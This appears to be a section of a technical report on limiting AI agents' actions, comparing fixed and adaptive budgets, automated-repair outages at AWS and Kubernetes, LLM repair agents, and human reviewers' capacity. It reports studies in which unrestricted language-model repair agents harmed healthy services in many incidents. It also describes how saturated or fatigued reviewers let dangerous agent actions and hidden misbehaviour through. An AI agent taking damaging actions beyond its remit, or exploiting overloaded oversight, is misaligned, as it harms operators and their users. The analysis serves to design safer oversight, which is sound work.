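No fixed number of sessions suited both phases. Three quarters of the server's memory holds 100 histories of 3,000 tokens but only 13 histories of 22,000 tokens. Without any control, the change in sessions was enough to make the server collapse.

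The successful memory limit resembles a fixed budget. The number of sessions it admits varies, but the controller only adds up what the sessions need and compares the total with fixed fractions of a fixed capacity. It does not respond to latency, errors or the state of the cache. In effect, it is a concurrency limit with weighted permits. Moving the thresholds from 75% and 95% to 65% and 85%, or to 85% and 98%, made no difference to recovery in the runs that Huang and Liu repeated.

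These experiments therefore support choosing the right unit at least as much as they support adaptation. A limit on the resource that runs out first needs less adjustment when the workload changes. *CONCUR* does not separate the two effects either, because it tests a memory-reading controller against fixed caps on the number of agents or requests, but not against a fixed cap on memory.

A session cap that Huang and Liu adjusted to the average memory per session also passed the test with changing sessions. But in one set of runs with the larger model, this cap took up to 21 minutes to end a collapse that the memory limit ended in under five.

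Operators often can't measure the scarce resource from outside. A company that runs its own model server knows how much memory it has, but a customer of a commercial provider sees only response times, errors and published limits. The total can also be wrong if capacity changes, for example when one of several servers fails and nobody updates the figure. In both cases the operator needs some signal of the system's health. Huang and Liu's evidence is also limited, because they used one type of processor, replayed or invented sessions instead of running live agents, and had clients that did not retry.

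### The case for fixed budgets

An operator can calculate the worst case of a fixed budget in advance. A token bucket that refills at r tokens per second and holds at most b tokens passes at most rt + b actions in t seconds, whatever else goes wrong. An adaptive budget with no upper limit has no such guarantee, because the number of actions it allows depends on how the controller responds to conditions that may not have occurred before.

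A fixed budget also needs no signal of the system's health, which can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. On Lu and colleagues' model server, the usual measurements looked healthy until just before the collapse. If a controller halves the limit after every error, five errors reduce a limit of 32 to 1. One faulty agent that keeps triggering errors, or an attacker who does so deliberately, could slow every agent under the same controller.

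Amazon's engineers make a related argument for designs that behave the same way in all conditions, an approach that *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (MacCárthaigh, 2023) calls constant work. Amazon's Route 53 service directs internet traffic away from failed servers, using machines that check whether servers are healthy. If a checker could support 10,000 checks but customers have set up only ten, it still sends 10,000 results every few seconds, most of them dummies. When a power failure makes thousands of servers fail their checks at once, the system has no extra work to do.

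Hyperplane, the system behind some of Amazon's load balancers, follows the same principle. Its machines reload their complete configuration every few seconds, even if nothing has changed. If they processed each change as it arrived, many changes at once would slow them down, and customers' retries would slow them further. AWS's *Doing Constant Work to Avoid Failures* gives the same reason for bounding the work in Route 53. Testing such a system on an ordinary day also tests most of what it will do in an emergency.

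An adaptive budget does behave differently in an emergency. If the database is healthy all year, the code that cuts the budget may first run during an outage. MacCárthaigh makes an exception for large websites, which can save a lot by switching off servers at night, when they may need only half as many as at their peak. Because the number of servers changes every day, engineers find faults in the process early. An operator can likewise lower agents' budgets on purpose at regular intervals and check that the budgets recover.

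Constant work also only partly fits agents. Health checks take so few resources that a system can send thousands of dummy ones, but dummy model calls would be expensive. A fixed budget limits agents' work without making it constant, so the load on the service still varies below the limit. Constant work is a refinement even for AWS, whose *REL04-BP03 Do constant work* rates the risk of doing without it as low.

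### A fixed ceiling with an adaptive limit beneath it

An operator can combine fixed and adaptive budgets by letting a controller lower the budget but never raise it above a fixed ceiling. In the database example, the ceiling would be the 200 requests a second calculated for normal conditions. If the controller wrongly classifies the database as healthy, the agents still send no more than the fixed budget would allow.

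The ceiling also prevents overshoot while the database is healthy. In the simulation with late readings, the rate climbed to 140 because nothing stopped it at the database's capacity of 100. With a ceiling of 100, no backlog would have formed.

When the database loses half its capacity, other traffic uses all that remains, so every agent request adds to the backlog. The benefit of adapting the budget depends on how quickly the controller reacts. The next table assumes that the controller halves the agents' budget at each check.

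| Agents' budget | Backlog after one minute | Time to process it at half capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 200 a second | 12,000 | 24 s |
| Halved every 10 seconds | about 3,900 | 8 s |
| Halved every 2 seconds | under 800 | 1.6 s |

With checks every 10 seconds, the wait still exceeds the 5-second timeout, so callers begin to retry, and their retries may keep the system overloaded. Only the faster controller keeps the wait below the timeout.

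The adaptive limit also needs a floor above zero. A controller that estimates health from the agents' own calls cannot detect a recovery if it has stopped all those calls. A floor also limits the harm from false alarms. It matters most for agents that repair the failing system, because they have the most work to do when health is poor. But the floors add up across agents, so if each of 100 agents may always send one request a second, the database receives up to 100 a second even when it has no spare capacity.

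Some published systems mix fixed and adaptive limits. MongoDB's *Client Backpressure* describes token buckets in the database that limit incoming requests. On MongoDB's cloud service, a separate program adjusts these limits according to live measurements. The client libraries have a fixed retry limit, by default two retries after an overload error, with a growing random wait before each. MongoDB acknowledges that a fixed number of retries can cause retry storms as overload grows. An early version of the design included token buckets for retries in the clients, but MongoDB removed them in March 2026. The server can still delay the clients' retries by sending a longer base wait with its errors.

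*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes the combined design in NVIDIA's software for generating training data with language models. The user caps the number of parallel requests to each model, and the software uses AIMD to adjust the working limit below that cap. When the provider returns a 429 error, the software waits for the time in the Retry-After field and cuts the limit by a fraction. After a run of successful requests, it raises the limit step by step until it reaches the cap.

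If a job uses the same model in two roles, such as writing answers and judging them, both roles share one ceiling. Retries after other errors have to wait for a free slot, so they can't push the total above the ceiling.

But the ceiling covers only one process, and large jobs run many. One example in the paper allows 32 parallel requests, and another splits a dataset across 32 jobs. Together, these settings would permit 1,024 requests at once. Each process would detect an overload only when its own requests were refused. Greco and colleagues therefore tell operators to limit the combined ceilings of all jobs that share a service. If the service could handle 200 requests at once, each of the 32 jobs would need a ceiling of six.

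## Repair agents and human approval

Cutting agents' budgets when a system is struggling is harder to justify if the agents' job is to repair it. Repair agents have the most work when the system is unhealthy, but their restarts and copies also add load when it can least absorb more. Operators often want a person to approve the riskier repairs, though people also have limited capacity.

### Repairs that overloaded Amazon's storage

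Automatic repairs caused overloads long before language models did. Amazon's Elastic Block Store provides virtual disks, called volumes, to the servers that customers rent, and keeps copies of each volume on several machines. If one machine loses contact with another that holds a copy, it treats the other as failed and looks for space for a new copy. The search normally takes milliseconds, and customers cannot use the volume until the system has chosen a new main copy.

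AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) describes how automated repair went wrong on April 21 that year. During a network upgrade, engineers mistakenly sent traffic onto a backup network that was too small for it, and many storage machines lost contact with one another. When the network returned, the machines all began searching for space to copy their data. They soon used up what was free, and those that found none kept searching. About 13% of the volumes in the affected zone became unusable.

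A cluster can have plenty of space for ordinary failures and still run out this way. Suppose it has 100 machines and is 90% full. Replacing the copies on one lost machine takes 0.9% of the total space, but replacing those on 25 takes 22.5%, more than twice the 10% that is free. Amazon's machines also kept their old copies until new ones existed, so no space was freed when the missing machines returned.

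The searches then caused more failures. A rare bug crashed machines that were closing many copy requests at once, and each crash left more volumes in need of copies. Slow requests to create volumes filled a pool of threads that the whole region shared, so customers in other zones got errors too. The cluster kept getting worse for almost 11 hours, until engineers found a way to block the futile searches. They then had to bring in spare servers from elsewhere in the region.

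AWS responded by adding spare capacity and making the machines wait longer between searches. It also planned to have them try to reconnect with their old partners before looking for new ones, since a partner that has lost contact may still hold the data.

### Two failed repairs in October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a similar failure. DynamoDB was unreachable for more than two and a half hours on the night of October 19, 2025. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers needs DynamoDB to renew its leases, which are temporary records that let it control each server. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., this software tried to restore leases across the whole fleet. The attempts timed out, and each timeout queued another attempt. The software recovered only after engineers throttled incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of its hosts,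 which emptied their queues.

A concurrency limit can prevent this kind of failure. Suppose the software can restore 100 leases a second and each attempt times out after a minute. If it divides its capacity among 100,000 attempts at once, they all time out. With a limit of 5,000 at a time, each batch takes 50 seconds and the whole fleet recovers in about 17 minutes.

Later that morning, another automatic repair removed healthy capacity. A system that checks Amazon's load balancers began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks alternated between failing and passing, so the system repeatedly took working equipment out of service and put it back. This extra work slowed the checks, and the delays triggered the automatic removal of capacity from whole zones. Engineers ended the connection errors by switching off the automatic removal. AWS is now adding a limit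 on how much capacity one load balancer can remove, which is an action budget for repairs.

An operator can calculate such a limit from the headroom. If a group of servers runs at utilisation ρ and should stay below ρ_max, a repair agent can take out at most this share of them:

1 − ρ/ρ_max.

With ten servers at 70% utilisation and a maximum of 90%, the agent can remove 22% of the servers, or two. If two servers then fail, the other eight run at 88%, and the agent can't remove any more, so the budget shrinks as failures spread. Restarting the two failed servers doesn't reduce capacity, so the limit should cover only servers that still do useful work.

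### Kubernetes' eviction limits

Kubernetes, which runs programs in units called pods on machines called nodes, has a repair budget that shrinks in steps. If a node stays out of contact for five minutes, Kubernetes starts to evict its pods so that replacements can run elsewhere. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, the default eviction rate depends on how many nodes in the same zone are unhealthy. The table applies the rule to a cluster with three zones of 100 nodes each.

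| Unhealthy nodes | Eviction rate | Time to evict them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in one zone | one node every 10 s | under 2 minutes |
| 54 in one zone | one node every 10 s | 9 minutes |
| 55 in one zone | one node every 100 s | 92 minutes |
| 99 in one zone | one node every 100 s | 165 minutes |
| All 100 in one zone | one node every 10 s | 17 minutes |
| All 300 | none | – |

The reduced eviction rate begins when 55% of a zone's nodes are unhealthy. In clusters of 50 nodes or fewer, evictions stop at that point instead.

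Many simultaneous failures probably share a cause. If each of 100 nodes were independently down 1% of the time, the chance of finding 55 down at once would be less than one in 10⁸⁰. A network fault that cuts off the zone for one minute a year is far more likely. In that case the nodes may be working normally, and evicting their pods would disrupt healthy programs.

The shared cause could also be real damage, such as a power failure. Slow eviction still helps somewhat, because the surviving nodes have to take on the work. Huawei Cloud's *Node Eviction Rate* warns that a high rate can overload the cluster, and that evicting too many pods at once can leave them with nowhere to run.

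When a whole zone fails, Kubernetes returns to the normal eviction rate, even though a broken connection to the zone would look the same. Its reason is that zones exist to let work move when one of them fails. In the example, if all nodes were 60% full, the two surviving zones would be 90% full after taking over the third zone's work. If every zone looks dead, the controller evicts nothing, because the most likely fault is in its own connection.

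The main objection is that the rule also delays real repairs. If a power failure destroys 55 nodes in the example, some pods wait an hour and a half instead of nine minutes. In a small cluster they wait until enough nodes recover or someone intervenes. T-Systems' *Instance Eviction Exception*, a troubleshooting page for pods stuck on faulty nodes, lists this suspension of evictions among the causes, and Huawei Cloud's *What Should I Do If a Pod Fails to Be Evicted?* describes the same rule, so customers apparently run into it. AWS nevertheless chose a stricter version for its own Kubernetes service. Its *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* gives a small-cluster threshold of 100,000 nodes instead of 50, so evictions stop in almost any cluster with an unhealthy zone.

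Stopping repairs leaves the decision to a person, so the system should raise an alarm when it stops them. An agent's budget can also be more selective than Kubernetes' rule. When failures spread, the operator can cut the budget for restarts, copies and removals, which add load or reduce capacity. The operator can reserve some capacity so that the agent can keep reading logs, which uses little capacity, and limiting incoming traffic, which reduces load.

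### Repairs by language models

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, tested GuardedAct, a system that checks a language model's proposed repairs. The model chooses from five types of action, such as restarting a service or rolling back a configuration. GuardedAct tries each action in a simulated copy of the system and estimates its blast radius, B, which is the expected degradation of nearby services, weighted by their traffic. It then computes a score:

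1 − (B/B_max) × (1 − r).

B_max is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions in the incident, and r measures how easy an action is to undo, from 0.1 for a restart to 0.9 for a configuration rollback. Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically, and the rest go to a person.

Under this formula, a configuration rollback always scores at least 0.9, so it runs automatically no matter how much damage the simulation predicts. A restart that is the only candidate scores 0.1, even if it would do almost no damage. An absolute limit on blast radius would avoid both problems.

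Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into a small social-network application, 100 times each.

| | Model acts directly | Fixed action types only | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within 5 minutes | 64% | 78% | 87% |
| Healthy services harmed by the repair | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 35% |

GuardedAct recovered more often and did less harm, but the recovery time probably leaves out the wait for approval. The simulation took 8.2 seconds per action, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the last two columns. Even if the remaining 0.6 seconds were all spent waiting for approval, each action that needed human approval would have waited less than two seconds.

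*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) restricts agents to seven typed actions, each with a declared way to repeat, reverse or compensate for it. A small trusted program checks every plan for scope, conflicts and rate limits before running it. The design also limits restarts to five services at a time and diverts traffic from heavily used services before restarting them. These limits matter because, in traces from Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and at most 177.

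Bindschaedler counted a repair as harmful if it made response times or errors more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. With unrestricted command-line tools, agents caused harm in 77% of simulated incidents. Typed actions reduced this to 24%, and adding a second agent to review the plans reduced it to 4%. On a running application, unrestricted agents caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents. Agents with typed actions caused no harm in 30 incidents, or in another 50 where the second agent reviewed their plans.

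The agents were about two seconds faster than Kubernetes' automatic restarts on services that receive outside traffic. On other services they were slower, taking 23 seconds instead of 10, because the model calls alone took 13. An operator could therefore let the automatic restart run first and call the agent only if the restart fails.

Both experiments used models of GPT-4's generation, so current agents may do less harm without restrictions. Bindschaedler's application also received only about 30 requests a second, too few to test whether the limits stop repairs from overloading a busy system. In their 2026 survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues found much stronger evidence for agents that diagnose faults than for agents that change systems. They propose a separate execution budget for each level of autonomy.

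### Reviewers as servers

When agents need approval, the reviewers form a separate queueing system. Three reviewers who each take an average of 12 minutes per request can together handle 15 an hour. The table gives the average wait before one of them starts a review, assuming requests arrive at random and review times are exponentially distributed.

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
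|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 13 minutes |
| 13.5 | 90% | 33 minutes |
| 14.25 | 95% | 73 minutes |
| 18 | 120% | grows without limit |

At 18 requests an hour, the backlog grows by three requests every hour. The queue is stable at 80% utilisation, but the wait is still far longer than the one minute that repairs took in Cai and colleagues' tests.

Agents can also work at night, when reviewers usually do not. If agents send four requests an hour around the clock, 64 are waiting after 16 hours without reviewers. The team, which can review 15 an hour, then needs almost six hours to clear them because new requests keep arriving. If agents send six an hour, the backlog grows every day, because they send 144 requests a day and the team can review only 120 in eight hours.

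Reviewers can stop the queue from growing by spending less time on each request. Bartolucci and Vivo model the chance that an error remains after r minutes of review as

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr).

Here p₀ is the chance of an error without review, p∞ is the part that no review can catch, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. Suppose 20% of requests contain an error, 2% of requests contain an error that review can never catch, and every 4 minutes of review halves the catchable errors that remain. The three reviewers are busy all the time in each row of the next table.

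| Requests per hour | Minutes per review | Requests with an undetected error | Undetected errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 4.3% | 0.6 |
| 18 | 10 | 5.2% | 0.9 |
| 30 | 6 | 8.4% | 2.5 |
| 60 | 3 | 12.7% | 7.6 |

Doubling the requests from 15 to 30 an hour roughly quadruples the undetected errors. The queue stays under control, so an operator who watches only the queue will see no problem.

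Some of these errors return as work for the same people. If each undetected error later takes an hour to correct, a request with a 12-minute review takes 14.6 minutes in total, and the team's capacity falls from 15 requests an hour to about 12. Shortening reviews raises capacity at first, but then corrections take up the time saved. With these figures, the team can't handle more than 17 requests an hour, however short the reviews are.

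Bartolucci and Vivo also show that reviewers have good reason to check less when the queue is long, because each review delays everything behind it. In one of their examples, when risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens, the reviewers' best policy changes from skipping drafts with up to an 11% chance of error to skipping those with up to a 33% chance. Reviewers may therefore check less when errors are more common, even if they are neither tired nor careless.

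### Evidence from code review

Reviews of agents' code changed in 2025 much as the model predicts. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects over seven months, and compared the first and second halves of each person's reviewing period. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews.

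Approval rates for human-written pull requests in these projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think reviewers became used to approving agents' work while their own workload grew. But the agents also received updates in 2025, and better code would earn more approvals and need fewer comments. The study did not measure code quality, queue length or reading time, so it cannot distinguish hasty reviews from justified trust.

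Patent examination provides more direct evidence that less time makes reviews worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of examiners whose promotions reduced the hours allotted to each application. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Code also seems to accumulate before release. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, in which AI tools up to and including autonomous agents raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. A shortage of reviewers could explain part of the gap, but so could testing, integration or a lack of demand for more releases.

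### Budgets measured in reviewers' time

If every action needs a useful review, reviewers' capacity must limit the agents' budget just as a database's capacity does. Naito states the condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. Naito has not calibrated the model on real institutions, but the inequality is the ordinary stability condition for a queue.

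Hiring more reviewers raises C but may not help for long. If load grows at a yearly rate g, multiplying capacity by k delays overload by ln k/ln(1 + g) years. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. If load grew sixfold in six months, the delay would be about ten weeks. Some institutions have limited the inflow instead. In 2026 arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, restricted each person to two submissions a month.

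An agent's operator can also reduce the share of actions that need approval. If this share is q, the reviewers can complete C reviews an hour and their target utilisation is ρ, the agents can take at most

ρC/q

actions an hour. The next table applies this to the three reviewers at 80% utilisation, with the shares and harm rates from GuardedAct's tests.

| Actions that need approval | Agents' limit per hour | Harm in GuardedAct's tests |
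|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 actions | 12% |
| 35% | 34 actions | about 5% |
| 80% | 15 actions | under 2% |

Going from the last row to the first raises the limit sixteenfold but makes harm at least six times as common. The strictest setting also cut the recovery rate from 94% to 65%, so requiring more approvals does not always make a system that needs repair safer.

Sending more actions for human approval can let more dangerous ones through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each further one. When the reviewer received 64% of the 125 actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer received all of them, 57% did. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it, so the exact percentages mean little for real teams. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*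 (2026) cites a single experimental comparison, in which sending only selected cases to reviewers caught about 15% more hidden misbehaviour than spreading their attention over every case, at the same rate of false alarms.

Bhati objects that if a person has to read every line, agents can never produce more than people can review. This is a good reason to let automated tests check low-risk work, but human review capacity still limits work that tests cannot verify. Using a second model as the reviewer may help, as it did in Bindschaedler's simulation, but that model can make mistakes too.

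Operators also need a rule for when the reviewers' queue is full. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that oversight of many agents can saturate faster than people can intervene. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a flood of approval requests should trigger either narrower permissions for the agent or a second approver. Narrower permissions reduce the load only if they stop the agent from proposing some actions, while a second approver doubles the work for each request. In the example, two approvals per request would cut the team's capacity from 15 requests an hour to 7.5.

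A cap on waiting requests is simpler. If at most 15 can wait for the three reviewers, a new request waits about an hour on average during working hours, and agents have to hold back further requests once the queue is full. The cap would slow urgent repairs, so an operator can approve a small budget of reversible repairs in advance and keep a reviewer free for other urgent repairs. Conditions may change while a request waits. Bindschaedler's program rechecks a plan's assumptions just before the plan takes effect, which would catch some approvals that are no longer valid.

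An adaptive budget based only on queue length would reward hasty reviews. If reviewers start approving requests after 3 minutes instead of 12, the queue empties, and the controller lets the agents send more requests. The operator can prevent this by calculating the budget from the time a proper review takes, and by having someone recheck a random sample of approved actions for missed errors.
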